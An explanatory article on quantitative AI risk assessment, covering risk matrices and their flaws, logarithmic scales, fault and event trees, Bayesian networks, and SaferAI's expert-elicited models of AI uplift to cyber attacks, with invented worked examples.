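# Quantitative risk assessment and risk tiers for AI systems

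## What are AI risk, risk assessment and risk tiers?

AI risk combines how likely an artificial intelligence system is to cause harm with how severe that harm would be. Risk assessment identifies the possible harms and estimates the likelihood and severity of each. Regulators use the results to sort systems into risk tiers, a small number of ordered classes, with higher tiers carrying stricter duties. The maker of a system in the lowest tier may have no special duties, while the maker of one in the highest may have to pay an outside body to test it before sale.

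Most of this vocabulary is older than AI, and specialists have never fully agreed on it. In *The Words of Risk Analysis*, Kaplan (1997) recalled that an early committee of the Society for Risk Analysis spent four years trying to define "risk", then gave up and suggested that each author choose a definition and explain it clearly. International standards still define risk in two ways, as Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*. The ISO guide behind many product-safety standards defines it in terms of the probability and severity of harm. ISO's standard for managing organisations defines it as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, which can be good or bad. A company that lists threats to its own business uses the organisational meaning. AI safety rules mostly concern harm to other people, so the product-safety meaning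 is the useful one here.

In an executive order of 29 September 2026, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence*, President Trump told federal agencies to write "super intelligence" or "SI" in place of "AI". Dickey explains in *AI by any other name?* that the new term covers the same systems that US law already defines as AI. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency for measurement and technical standards, has since renamed its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

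### Hazard, harm and exposure

A hospital might use two AI systems. One books appointments by matching patients' requests to free slots in the clinics' calendars. The other checks vital signs and laboratory results and alerts a nurse to signs of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

| Term | Meaning | Appointment scheduler | Sepsis alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard | A source of possible harm: a capability, a defect or a way of using the system | Books the wrong clinic or the wrong day | Stays silent for a patient with sepsis, or goes off so often that nurses stop looking |
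| Harm | The damage itself, in a unit that somebody can count | Lost hours, a late check-up | Deaths, lasting organ damage |
| Likelihood | How probable the harm is | High for lost hours, low for injury | Depends on how often the alert misses a case and whether a nurse notices anyway |
| Severity | How bad the harm would be | Usually slight | Up to death |
| Exposure | How often, and for how many people, the system operates in conditions where it could cause harm | Every booking | Every hour of every monitored patient's stay |
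| Risk | Likelihood and severity together | Low | High, unless the safeguards are good |

People often confuse hazard with risk. In *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, which risk analysts still cite for its definitions, Kaplan and Garrick (1981) used an ocean crossing to distinguish the two. The ocean is a hazard. Crossing it in a rowboat is a great risk, but crossing it on the liner Queen Elizabeth is a small one because the ship is a safeguard. They argued that adding safeguards can make a risk as small as anyone likes, but never zero. Knowledge is also a safeguard. A driver who knows about the hole in the road around the corner runs less risk than one who does not, and the same is true of a nurse who knows which kinds of patient the sepsis alert tends to miss.

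Developers publish test scores for what their AI models can do, such as finding flaws in software, and readers mistake these scores for measurements of risk. Touzet and colleagues object that a capability is a source of risk, so a capability score is an input to a risk estimate, not the result. Whether anyone gets hurt also depends on who wants to do damage and which targets they choose. For example, a very capable model that nobody can access is a large hazard with hardly any exposure.

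### Expected harm, and what an average hides

The simplest way to combine likelihood and severity is to multiply them. The product is the expected harm, meaning the average damage over many repetitions of the same situation. For a system in regular use, exposure comes in as well:

expected harm per year = uses per year × probability of harm per use × severity of the harm

When several possible harms are measured in the same unit, the expected harm is the sum of each harm's probability times its severity. This average is nearly all a hospital needs to know about misbooked appointments, which are frequent and never do much harm.

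It is a poor guide to rare disasters. Kaplan and Garrick thought "probability times consequence" a misleading definition, because it puts an unlikely catastrophe on a level with a frequent nuisance. They proposed that a risk analysis should answer three questions:

1. What can happen?
2. How likely is it?
3. If it does happen, what are the consequences?

The risk is then the full list of scenarios, R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)}, where sᵢ is a possible course of events, pᵢ is its probability and xᵢ is the damage it would do. Kaplan later gave the example of a fire or explosion, with a likelihood of 0.01%, that would do $100,000 of damage, injure two people, cause environmental problems and embarrass the company. Multiplying the money by the likelihood gives an expected loss of $10, which leaves out the two injuries.

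The figures below are invented. They describe one year of a medical product that can fail in three ways, at most one of which happens in any year.

| What can happen | Probability | Injuries | Expected injuries | Probability of at least this many injuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An isolated error | 10% | 1 | 0.1 | 11.01% |
| A faulty update in one hospital | 1% | 10 | 0.1 | 1.01% |
| An unnoticed fault in every hospital | 0.01% | 1,000 | 0.1 | 0.01% |

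The expected harm is 0.3 injuries a year. A product that injured one person about every three years, and never did anything worse, would have about the same average. The last column, which adds up the probabilities from the bottom, shows the difference. Plotted against the number of injuries, these sums form what Kaplan and Garrick called a risk curve, and they held that the curve, not its average, is the risk. Because the probabilities are themselves uncertain, they recommended a family of curves, one for each level of confidence. An analyst can then be 90% confident, for example, that harm of a given size happens no more often than the 90% curve shows.

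Paté-Cornell (2025) argues in *Quantitative Risk Analysis* that a decision-maker who dreads extreme losses needs to see the extremes, which an average does not show. She cites the crew of BP's well in the Gulf of Mexico in 2010, who had been through several near misses and hoped that the catastrophe would not come on their watch. She thinks a decision to ignore a rare but grave event should at least be explicit.

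Critics of early nuclear risk studies complained that no list of scenarios is complete, and that the danger lies in whatever the analysts did not think of. Kaplan and Garrick replied by adding an "other" category to the list and asking what probability the evidence supports for it. The main evidence is that no unlisted scenario has happened so far. That is useful evidence after decades of running similar reactors but very weak evidence for an AI model released last month, so the probability assigned to "other" has to stay large.

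### Naming, ranking and quantifying

Few AI risk assessments produce a curve. Many only list the risks, or group them by type in a taxonomy. For the sepsis alert, the list might include missed cases, false alarms, worse results for some groups of patients and leaks of medical records. Such a list covers what can happen, but not the other two questions.

Ranking puts the entries in order. An assessor labels each harm by likelihood, such as "rare" or "likely", and by severity, such as "minor" or "catastrophic". The assessor often then turns the labels into scores or looks up a rank in a risk matrix, a grid of likelihood categories against severity categories. Touzet and colleagues note that the British government does this in its National Risk Register to compare threats as different as pandemics and cyber attacks. Quantifying means giving each scenario a probability and an amount of harm,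 with a range to show how uncertain the figures are.

Verbal ratings are quick, and Paté-Cornell accepts them when the right action seems obvious or an emergency leaves no time for anything else. But she objects that the ratings mix what experts know with what they fear or wish. Verbal ratings also tend to leave out the links between failures. A shortage of nurses, for example, makes it more likely both that a sepsis alert goes unanswered and that nobody notices the illness at the bedside. An assessor who rates the two problems separately will underestimate the risk of both happening together.

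Touzet and colleagues favour numbers partly because analysts can later check them against incident records and trial results and correct them. A rating of "moderate" is much harder to prove wrong. But they warn that an estimate is only as reliable as its assumptions, and that people give figures too much weight, especially precise ones.

Long before modern AI, Kaplan and Garrick distinguished frequency, the share of trials in which something happens, from probability, a degree of confidence. They defined the scale with an imagined basket of coupons numbered 1 to 1,000. Someone who is as confident that an event will happen as that they will draw a coupon numbered 632 or lower gives the event a probability of 0.632. On this view, a lack of data is the reason to use probabilities, because they express how much or how little anyone knows. Probabilities can therefore be used for AI despite the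 common objection that it has too little history to support them, though an estimate for a new kind of AI failure may still be inaccurate.

### Tiers, triggers and tolerances

A risk tier is a class of systems with its own set of duties. A regulator might put the appointment scheduler in a bottom tier with no duties beyond the ordinary law, and the sepsis alert in a higher tier where makers must supply clinical evidence. A trigger is the measurable level or condition at which a duty begins. For the alert, the trigger could be giving advice about a life-threatening illness, which an official can check from the product's description. Risk tolerance is the amount of risk a regulator or organisation is prepared to accept, such as the number of missed cases a hospital will accept in return for the cases the alert catches early.

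Crossing a trigger therefore does not show that a system is too dangerous. The sepsis alert may cross one, and an evaluation may then find that its risk is well within the tolerance. A trigger has to be easy to check, so it is usually based on a proxy for risk. A tolerance is a value judgment, and Paté-Cornell argues that analysts should consider the decision-maker's preferences only after estimating the risk. NIST's *Framing Risk* (2023), part of the agency's AI Risk Management Framework, defines tolerance but does not prescribe a level.

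Inherent risk is the risk without safeguards, and residual risk is what remains once they are in place. The inherent risk of the sepsis alert is the risk patients would face if staff relied on it alone. In practice, nurses still do their rounds and the hospital may review missed cases, so the residual risk is smaller. A regulator can base tiers on either one. Tiers based on residual risk give makers a reason to build good safeguards, but somebody must then test those safeguards before anyone knows how much testing the system needs. Tiers based on inherent risk avoid this circularity, but they initially treat careful and careless makers alike.

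Regulators accept these complications because scrutiny takes time and money. An assessor who spends a month on the appointment scheduler has a month less for the sepsis alert. If the scheduler faced the same scrutiny as the alert, its developer might well drop it rather than pay for a clinical trial, and the hospital would lose a useful tool that could hardly have hurt anyone. NIST similarly advises organisations that trying to eliminate risk entirely can waste scarce resources, and that the highest risks in a given setting call for the most thorough treatment.

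Tiers are more practical than scrutiny that rises smoothly with risk, because duties are discrete (a company either hires an outside assessor or it doesn't) and makers want to know their duties before they start building. The drawback is that two nearly identical systems can fall into different tiers, and a maker just above a boundary has a reason to describe its product in a way that puts it in the lower tier.

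### Model, product and use

Suppose the hospital now lets its appointment scheduler decide which patients get the earliest slots. The software may be the same as before, but a bad decision can delay a cancer diagnosis. Because the risk changes with the use, an assessor has to be clear about what they are assessing.

The model is the trained program that turns inputs into outputs. A general-purpose model can perform many tasks in many products. The same language model might read patients' messages for the scheduler and nurses' notes for the sepsis alert. A product is what a company builds on a model and sells, with instructions, data connections and safeguards. A use is one deployment of that product in a given place and for a specific purpose.

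Different people know different things about each. The developer of a model can measure its capabilities and defects but, as NIST notes, often has no information about how customers will use it, and so can say little about exposure. The maker of a product knows its intended purpose and can test for that. The hospital knows its own patients and staff, but may not recognise that its use creates risks the developer never saw. Kaplan and Garrick illustrate this sort of gap with a story in which some people in Los Angeles put a rattlesnake in a man's mailbox. If asked whether it was risky to reach in, the man would have said no. A hospital is in the same position when it doesn't know about a defect its supplier has already found.

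Legal schemes differ in whether they tier products, uses or models. Medical device rules mostly classify products by the purpose the maker declares. Other laws classify uses, such as hiring or lending, and rules for general-purpose models apply to the model itself, whatever others build on it. A low rating for one does not carry over to the others. An ordinary model can be put to a dangerous use, and a defect in a popular model can appear in every product built on it at the same time. Assessors who review those products separately may each record an isolated error and have no reason to list the risk of the same fault occurring in every hospital.

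## How do risk scores and matrices work, and where do they mislead?

The most common way to rank AI risks is to score them for likelihood and severity. Murphy and Matthews report in *Making AI Risk Assessment More Objective* (2026) that industry teams rely mostly on their own judgment for these ratings. Even when the ratings are sound, combining them with simple arithmetic can rank risks in the wrong order.

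### Building a five-by-five matrix

Suppose a hospital wants to rank the ways its AI systems could cost it money. It could build a risk matrix as follows.

1. Fix the period and the unit of harm, here one year and euros.
2. Divide the possible likelihoods into five bands and number them from 1 to 5.
3. Do the same for severity.
4. Multiply the two band numbers to get a score for each of the 25 cells.
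5. Group the scores into colours. In this hospital a score of 1 to 5 is green and needs no action, 6 to 10 is amber and gets a yearly review, and 12 or more is red and goes to the board.

| Likelihood in a year | Severity 1: under €10,000 | 2: €10,000 to €100,000 | 3: €100,000 to €1 million | 4: €1 to €10 million | 5: over €10 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5: over 60% | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 | 25 |
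| 4: 30 to 60% | 4 | 8 | 12 | 16 | 20 |
| 3: 10 to 30% | 3 | 6 | 9 | 12 | 15 |
| 2: 1 to 10% | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
| 1: under 1% | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |

These bands are invented, but many real matrices are similar. Suppose the sepsis alert has a 5% chance of failing unnoticed during the year, and that this failure would cost €2 million in compensation. The risk falls in likelihood band 2 and severity band 4, so it scores 8 and is rated amber. The hospital chose the line between amber and red rather than calculating it, so the colours reflect a judgment about risk tolerance that staff who fill in the matrix later may not notice.

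### Scores with more than two ingredients

To combine several criteria into a weighted score, the assessor rates each one, multiplies the rating by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose severity counts for 50%, the number of people affected for 30% and the difficulty of undoing the harm for 20%. A system with ratings of 5, 2 and 2 scores 3.5, and so does one with ratings of 3, 4 and 4. The first might kill a few people and the second might inconvenience thousands, but the total doesn't show the difference. Assessors for the British government's National Risk Register also score each kind of impact from 0 to 5 and then merge the scores into one, according to the Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology*.

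Some formulas also give credit for safeguards. Murphy and Matthews offer this one, with every rating on a scale from 1 to 5:

risk score = likelihood × impact × (1 − control effectiveness ÷ 5)

Even the worst possible rating for controls lowers the risk score by a fifth, and the best rating lowers it to zero, although no safeguard removes a risk completely.

Failure mode and effects analysis, which Touzet and colleagues count among the classical techniques that could be adapted to advanced AI, goes through a product part by part and asks how each part could fail. Engineers traditionally rate every failure from 1 to 10 on three scales and multiply the ratings to get a risk priority number:

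risk priority number = severity × occurrence × detectability

The detectability scale is reversed, so a 10 means that existing checks would almost certainly miss the failure. In an invented example, the sepsis alert might stop sending alarms after an update (severity 10, occurrence 2, detectability 4), for a score of 80, or it might send every alarm twice (severity 3, occurrence 7, detectability 5), for a score of 105. A team working from the highest score down would fix the duplicate alarms first, despite their lower severity.

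### Why multiplying ranks is not multiplying quantities

Band numbers are ranks, so they show the order of things but not how far apart they are. Similarly, a runner who finishes fourth does not usually take twice as long as the runner who finishes second. Multiplying two ranks treats the gaps between ranks as if they were known distances.

When a risk score is the product of two band numbers, the ranking of risks can depend on how the bands are numbered. A risk in likelihood band 1 and severity band 5 scores 5, and a risk in likelihood band 2 and severity band 3 scores 6. If the bands on both scales are renumbered 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000, they stay in the same order, but the first risk now scores 10,000 and the second 1,000.

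The hospital's matrix makes this kind of mistake with perfectly accurate inputs:

| | Likelihood | Loss if it happens | Score | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk A | 11% | €1.1 million | 3 × 4 = 12 (red) | €121,000 |
| Risk B | 9% | €9 million | 2 × 4 = 8 (amber) | €810,000 |

Risk B has the lower score but nearly seven times the expected loss. The two likelihoods hardly differ but fall in different bands. The losses differ about eightfold, but this doesn't affect the scores because both losses are in band 4.

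The open-ended top band can hide far more. A 0.9% chance of losing €1 billion scores 5, which is green ("no action"). Its expected loss is €9 million, about 74 times that of risk A, which goes to the board. Many people worry most about such rare, enormous losses from AI.

### What a matrix can rank correctly

Cox (2008) analyzed risk matrices mathematically in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* and found that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards (for example, less than 10%). Many of the other pairs share a rating even when the risks differ greatly in size. In the hospital's matrix, the cell for likelihood 2 and severity 4 covers expected losses from €10,000 to €1 million.

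Cox also asked what the colours can promise. Eight to Late's *Cox’s risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009), a blog post, goes through his proof, which starts from three modest requirements:

- Every risk in a red cell should be larger than every risk in a green cell.
- Raising likelihood and severity a little should not take a risk straight from green to red.
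- Risks of equal size should get the same colour, at least at the red and green ends.

For a three-colour matrix with three or four bands on each axis, only one colouring meets all three conditions. The left column and bottom row are green, the top right corner is red (one cell in a three-by-three matrix, four in a four-by-four), and the remaining cells are yellow.

A small calculation shows why so few cells in a risk matrix can be red. Suppose a 3×3 matrix divides likelihood and severity, each scored from 0 to 1, into equal thirds, and risk is their product. The cell for unlikely but severe risks contains products up to ⅓ × 1, or 0.33. The cell for likely but moderate risks contains products starting at ⅔ × ⅓, or 0.22. If the first cell is green, the second cannot be red, because some of the risks in the second are smaller than some of those in the first. Finer grids have the same problem,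 because lines of equal risk are curved and cell edges are straight.

Matrices do worst when likely harms tend to be slight and severe harms tend to be rare. Cox showed that they can then be "worse than useless", meaning that tossing a coin would give better decisions. For example, if a two-by-two matrix is divided at 0.5 on each axis and every risk's likelihood and severity add up to 0.75, each yellow risk has a smaller product of likelihood and severity than each green one. A risk with likelihood 0.4 and severity 0.35 is green because it is low on both axes, and its product is 0.14. A risk with likelihood 0.65 and severity 0.1 is yellow because it is high on one axis, but its product is only 0.065. Eight to Late notes that likelihood and severity are commonly related in this way in practice. AI systems often fit the pattern, since small errors happen daily and disasters seldom or never.

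Cox judges risk matrices by expected harm. A regulator especially worried about catastrophes may want rare but severe risks rated red even when their expected harm doesn't justify it, but the hospital's matrix gives those risks lower scores instead.

### How people fill matrices in, and why they keep them

Assessors also introduce errors. Eight to Late's *On the limitations of scoring methods for risk analysis* (2009) cites an analysis in which the risk consultant Douglas Hubbard found that 75% of answers on five-point scales were a 3 or a 4. If assessors scored both axes this way, independently, more than half of all risks would fall in four of the matrix's 25 cells. The same post cites research by Budescu, Broomell and Po, who found that people interpret words such as "likely" very differently, even when given guidelines.

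Defenders of matrices can accept most of this. A matrix takes few resources to make, anyone can read it, and filling it in gets people from different departments to talk about what could go wrong. *How People Understand Risk Matrices* (Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues, 2021) notes that risk managers often use one as a prompt for thinking about outcomes and remedies. Careful definitions also help. In a comment on Eight to Late's post about the theorem, Glen Alleman described a crewed spaceflight programme that defined all five levels on each axis in engineering terms for each class of risk, such as propulsion. Even Cox recommended using matrices cautiously and clearly explaining the judgments in them, rather than banning them.

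This is a good defence of matrices as an aid to discussion. It is much weaker when a score decides which legal duties apply, because people can then assign those duties without having the discussion.

### Bands that grow by a fixed multiple

A better matrix makes each band a fixed multiple of the one below, on both axes. Levine (2012), in *Improving risk matrices*, argued that such logarithmic scales better separate hazards of very different sizes. The assessor should add the band numbers on such a grid rather than multiply them, because adding logarithms is the same as multiplying the underlying quantities.

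The possible error is then limited. If every band is ten times the one below, a risk whose total is one point lower can still be almost ten times larger, but when totals differ by two points or more, the order is always right, except in open-ended bands. Risks A and B would still be ranked in the wrong order if a boundary lay at 10%, but a mistake on the scale of the billion-euro loss could not happen as long as the severity bands continued far enough upwards.

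The likelihood bands in the UK's National Risk Register increase by a factor of about five. The Cabinet Office's *Risk assessments*, from an earlier edition of the register, lists them as under 0.2%, 0.2 to 1%, 1 to 5%, 5 to 25% and over 25%. It lists the impact levels as minor, limited, moderate, significant and catastrophic. Each likelihood is the chance of a plausible worst case, not of every version of the event. The UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (July 2026) rated a future pandemic as catastrophic in impact, with a likelihood of 5 to 25%.

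Such scales are harder to read, because many people take level 4 to be only slightly more than level 3. Sutherland and colleagues tested this in two online experiments with 2,699 people, who compared flood risks using either a matrix or a paragraph of text. The matrix was not always better than the text. Labels that grew with the quantities, such as 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625, improved understanding. *Which risk should I fix?*, a leaflet from the Winton Centre in Cambridge, which ran the experiments, reports that people answered 7 of 18 comparison questions correctly with a standard matrix and 11 with a redesigned one whose cells get larger towards the high-risk corner.

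### A banded scale for AI

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) presents a scale of this kind for general-purpose AI, with a spreadsheet to guide assessors. It has six severity levels, defined by deaths, financial losses, lost jobs, environmental damage and other harms. It also has nine likelihood levels, mostly in tenfold steps, for the chance of harm within a stated period such as one or five years. A table converts each pair of severity and likelihood levels into a risk level from 0 to 9. The extract below shows three of the nine likelihood levels.

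| Severity level | Deaths, at least | Risk level if likelihood is 1 in 10 or more | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Marginal but non-trivial | 1 | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| 2. Tragic | 20 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 3. Severe | 700 | 7 | 5 | 2 |
| 4. Devastating | 40,000 | 8 | 6 | 4 |
| 5. Extreme | 3.5 million | 9 | 7 | 5 |
| 6. Globally catastrophic | 500 million | 9 | 8 | 7 |

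Wisakanto and colleagues use a risk scale on which a rare catastrophe can still rank high. A one-in-a-million chance of 500 million deaths reaches level 7, the same as a one-in-ten chance of 700 deaths. The expected deaths are 500 in the first case and 70 in the second, so risks that differ about sevenfold can share a level. The steps between severity levels also widen, from about 20-fold to more than 140-fold, because they assume that harm from AI can cascade through society.

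Assessors do not have to guess the likelihood of a whole disaster at once. They break it into steps, and in the simplest case there are three factors:

P(harmful scenario) = P(capability exists) × P(capability misused, if it exists) × P(harm occurs, if misused)

Suppose a team thinks there is a 50% chance that a model can find serious flaws in hospital software, a 4% chance that, if it can, somebody uses it for an attack, and a 10% chance that such an attack kills at least 20 people. The product is 0.2%, or 1 in 500, which falls in the band from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, so the risk level is 4. These are real probabilities, so multiplying them is valid as long as each one assumes that the earlier steps have happened. Test results can help estimate the probability of a step. For example, if testers got past a model's safety filter in 30% of attempts, that is partial evidence about how often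 attackers would. Full probabilistic models use longer chains and carry the uncertainty in each estimate through to the result.

The spreadsheet reports the highest risk level among the scenarios for each part of the system, so mild scenarios cannot dilute a severe one. But a part with 50 scenarios at level 5 looks no worse than a part with only one.

### Do assessors agree?

A score that triggers legal duties should not depend on who assigned it. An earlier proposal, *Quantitative AI Risk Assessments: Opportunities and Challenges*, likened an AI assessment to a home inspection. Buyers can rely on a home inspection partly because they expect a second inspector to find the same problems. There is little evidence that people who assess AI systems are that consistent.

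Cox warned that two users of a matrix can give opposite ratings to the same risk. Murphy and Matthews add that developers have a motive to score low, since a high rating can delay a launch or require more spending on controls. They want assessors to judge 64 observable factors instead of guessing at likelihood and impact. To rate the likelihood of biased decisions, for instance, an assessor would check whether anyone has tested for bias and whether the application is new. As a rule of thumb, the rating starts at 1 and rises by one for each factor that applies. A system with many users and data that is both very sensitive and very valuable therefore gets at least a 4 for the impact of a leak. These factors are easier to audit than a hunch, but the rating depends on how finely the list divides a concern. Data is often sensitive and valuable for the same reason, so counting both can raise the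 rating twice for one concern.

Wisakanto and colleagues have team members make estimates separately, compare their reasoning where the estimates differ widely, and keep the highest estimate that remains. Keeping the highest guards against complacency, but it may also lead larger teams to produce higher scores. The researchers acknowledge that the results "may not be perfectly reproducible", and they warn on their project website, PRA for AI, of inconsistent assessments where a scenario has no precedent.

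Neither group measured how often two teams reach the same score for the same AI system. Murphy and Matthews say their method still needs testing in real organisations, and Wisakanto and colleagues leave consistency to future studies. Those studies would need to correct for chance agreement. Suppose two assessors both gave a 3 or 4 three-quarters of the time, as in Hubbard's analysis, split those ratings evenly between the two scores, and spread the rest evenly over the other scores. They would match on about 30% of items by chance. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, corrects for this, so that 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. If these assessors matched on half of all items, their kappa would be only about 0.28.

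## How can the harm from an AI system be estimated in numbers?

Probabilistic risk assessment breaks an accident into steps, gives each step a probability and combines them into an overall risk. Engineers use it for machines that could do enormous damage but have rarely or never done so, which leaves few accidents to count. The landmark example is the Reactor Safety Study (WASH-1400), which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 1975. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, call it the first large-scale use of the approach to estimate the chance of catastrophic failure in a complex engineered system.

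Until 1966, nuclear regulators argued that a reactor's physical barriers would contain any accident, so nobody had to know how likely an accident was. That year, experts recognised that a molten core in a large reactor could break through the barriers. Regulators then needed numbers to support the argument that severe accidents were possible but very improbable.

WASH-1400 drew heavy criticism, and in January 1979 the commission partly rejected it, saying that it no longer considered the overall risk estimate reliable. But the study had also ranked the causes of accidents, and found that small leaks, routine disturbances and human error added more to the risk than the dramatic failures regulators had concentrated on. In March 1979, at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, a valve stuck open and let coolant escape, operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling, and part of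 the core melted. The accident fit the study's ranking of causes, which held up better than its overall risk estimate. Probabilistic assessment later became a foundation of nuclear regulation, which now includes numerical limits on how often a core may suffer damage.

### Fault trees, event trees and Bayesian networks

A fault tree starts with the accident and works backwards to its causes. Suppose the accident is that a hospital patient's sepsis goes unnoticed for six hours. Two things have to go wrong: the sepsis alert gives no warning AND the nurse misses the signs at the bedside. The alert gives no warning if its algorithm misses the case OR its data feed is down. With invented probabilities of 20% for the algorithm, 5% for the data feed and 25% for the nurse, the calculation is:

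P(no warning) = 1 − (0.80 × 0.95) = 24%

P(sepsis unnoticed) = 0.24 × 0.25 = 6%

The tree also shows which repairs would help most. A perfect data feed would lower the result only from 6% to 5%, while halving the nurse's error rate would lower it to 3%.

An event tree starts with a failure and works forwards to the possible outcomes. Suppose a faulty update silences the alert. The IT team has an 80% chance of noticing the same day. If it doesn't, there is a 50% chance that a patient develops sepsis in the meantime, and a 25% chance that the nurse then misses the sepsis.

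| IT team notices? | Patient develops sepsis? | Nurse catches it? | Probability | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | – | – | 80% | No harm |
| No | No | – | 10% | No harm |
| No | Yes | Yes | 7.5% | Treatment on time |
| No | Yes | No | 2.5% | Late treatment |

If one such update happens every year, the hospital can expect one late treatment in about 40 years.

Both calculations assume that the failures are independent. A Bayesian network can drop that assumption. It is a diagram of variables joined by arrows, with a table for each variable that gives its probabilities under every combination of the variables pointing to it. Here, staffing affects two failures at once:

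| Shift | Share of shifts | Alert goes unanswered | Nurse misses the signs | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-staffed | 20% | 40% | 50% | 20% |
| Fully staffed | 80% | 5% | 10% | 0.5% |

Across all shifts, the alert goes unanswered 12% of the time and the nurse misses the signs 18% of the time. Both failures happen together 4.4% of the time, rather than the 2.2% that multiplying the two figures would give, because they cluster on short-staffed shifts. The network also works in reverse. If both failures have happened, there is a 91% chance that the shift was short-staffed. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) recommends Bayesian networks for AI risk partly because analysts can begin with experts' assumptions and revise them as observations come in.

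A drawback of these networks is that someone may have to supply many probabilities. A variable with ten yes-or-no causes, for example, needs a table with 1,024 rows. Jackson and colleagues note that a standard network also cannot directly represent attackers and defenders reacting to each other, because its arrows cannot form a loop.

### SaferAI's six steps

In December 2025 the research organisation SaferAI adapted these techniques to general-purpose AI. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, set out six steps:

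1. Choose scenarios that represent the main ways in which harm could happen.
2. Split each scenario into factors that somebody can estimate.
3. Estimate the baseline, which is the harm without AI.
4. Choose indicators, such as test scores, that show how capable an AI system is.
5. Ask experts for the uplift, meaning how much each factor would change if attackers had an AI system with those scores.
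6. Combine the estimates into a distribution of possible total harm.

The team first tried the method on cyber attacks. Combining types of attacker, target and attack gave 560 possible scenarios. The team cut these to nine, preferring attacks that were already common and realistic for the attacker, and that AI would probably help with.

Each scenario has the same basic formula:

expected harm per year = attackers × attempts per attacker per year × probability of success × damage per success

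An attack succeeds only if the attacker completes every step in a chain. Each step's probability assumes that the previous step has worked. If each of ten steps has a 90% chance of success, the whole attack has only a 35% chance. If AI raises the chance of passing a hard step from 40% to 80%, it doubles the chance that the whole attack succeeds, while raising a step from 90% to 100% increases that chance by only a ninth. The method assesses steps separately because AI can help greatly with a step that was not an obstacle for the attacker.

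For the baseline, the team used incident reports, industry surveys and case studies, and had a specialist review every scenario. To test whether reviewers would accept the numbers without scrutiny, the team secretly falsified three of the twelve probabilities it sent to one of them, along with the reasons given. He objected to all three, which is encouraging, but the team tested only one reviewer.

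### A worked example

The figures below are invented.

| Factor | Without AI | With AI | Multiplied by | Share of the increase (rounded) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 50 | 60 | 1.2 | 15% |
| Attempts per attacker per year | 4 | 6 | 1.5 | 33% |
| Probability of success | 6% | 9% | 1.5 | 33% |
| Damage per success | $200,000 | $250,000 | 1.25 | 18% |
| **Expected harm per year** | **$2.4 million** | **$8.1 million** | **3.375** | **100%** |

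No factor rises by more than half, but the expected harm more than triples.

How much of the extra $5.7 million each of the four factors contributes depends on the order in which they change. The rise in the number of attackers adds $480,000 if it comes first, while everything else is still at the baseline, but $1.35 million if it comes last. Shapley values, a tool from game theory, average each factor's contribution over every possible order. SaferAI applies them to the logarithm of the harm, where the order doesn't matter because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms. The share for attempts is then ln 1.5 ÷ ln 3.375, or exactly a third.

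A defender can use the same table to compare remedies. Bringing the success rate back to 6% would reduce the harm to $5.4 million a year, while bringing the number of attackers back to 50 would reduce it only to $6.75 million.

The "with AI" column is based on the assumption that every attacker can use the AI system freely, so it comes close to an inherent risk. SaferAI made the same assumption in its cyber models because it judged that determined users could get past most safeguards, but it suggested adding a factor for access as safeguards improve. If only 30% of the attackers in the example could get past the safeguards, and the rest carried on without the AI system, the residual risk would be about $4.1 million a year.

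### Getting the numbers from experts

Nobody has measured how much an AI system helps at each step of each kind of attack, and nobody can measure this for future systems. SaferAI therefore used expert elicitation, a structured procedure for getting numerical estimates, with their uncertainty, from specialists. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) report that they approached 43 cybersecurity experts and nine agreed to take part.

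The experts estimated, for example, how likely a certain kind of criminal group would be to complete a given step if its AI could solve test tasks up to a given difficulty. The tasks came from two benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks. Cybench has 40 puzzles of the kind used in hacking competitions, and BountyBench has 40 real software flaws. Some of the estimates were only weakly related to the benchmark they were linked to. For example, the researchers linked the size of ransom payments to Cybench, while admitting that payments probably have little to do with either benchmark.

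For each question, the experts gave the lowest and highest plausible values, a best guess, and their confidence that the true value lay between the two extremes. Letting people choose their own confidence level is meant to curb overconfidence. The experts answered alone, discussed their reasons in a workshop led by experienced forecasters, and then answered alone again. With ten factors and five levels of AI capability, a single scenario required 50 answers from each expert, took eight weeks and cost about $10,000.

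SaferAI had the resources to do this for only one of its nine scenarios. For the other eight, it had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, play five fictional cybersecurity experts with different backgrounds. A human expert then checked the results for implausible figures.

The last step is Monte Carlo simulation, which means drawing random values for the uncertain inputs again and again to see how the result varies. The researchers first turn each expert's answers into a probability distribution. For quantities with no natural upper limit, they use one whose mean is:

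mean = (minimum + 4 × most likely value + maximum) ÷ 6

In the worked example, a distribution that runs from 3 to 13 attempts a year and peaks at 5 has a mean of 6. The computer then draws a value for every factor and multiplies them. One draw might be 45 attackers, 8 attempts, a 5% chance of success and $400,000 of damage, for a total of $7.2 million. The next might be 90 attackers, 7 attempts, a 14% chance of success and $300,000 of damage, for $26.5 million. After many thousands of draws, the researchers sort the totals and find, for example, the level that only 5% of them exceed. All the values in a draw come from the same expert, so an expert who is pessimistic about one factor can also be pessimistic about the others.

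### What the cyber models found

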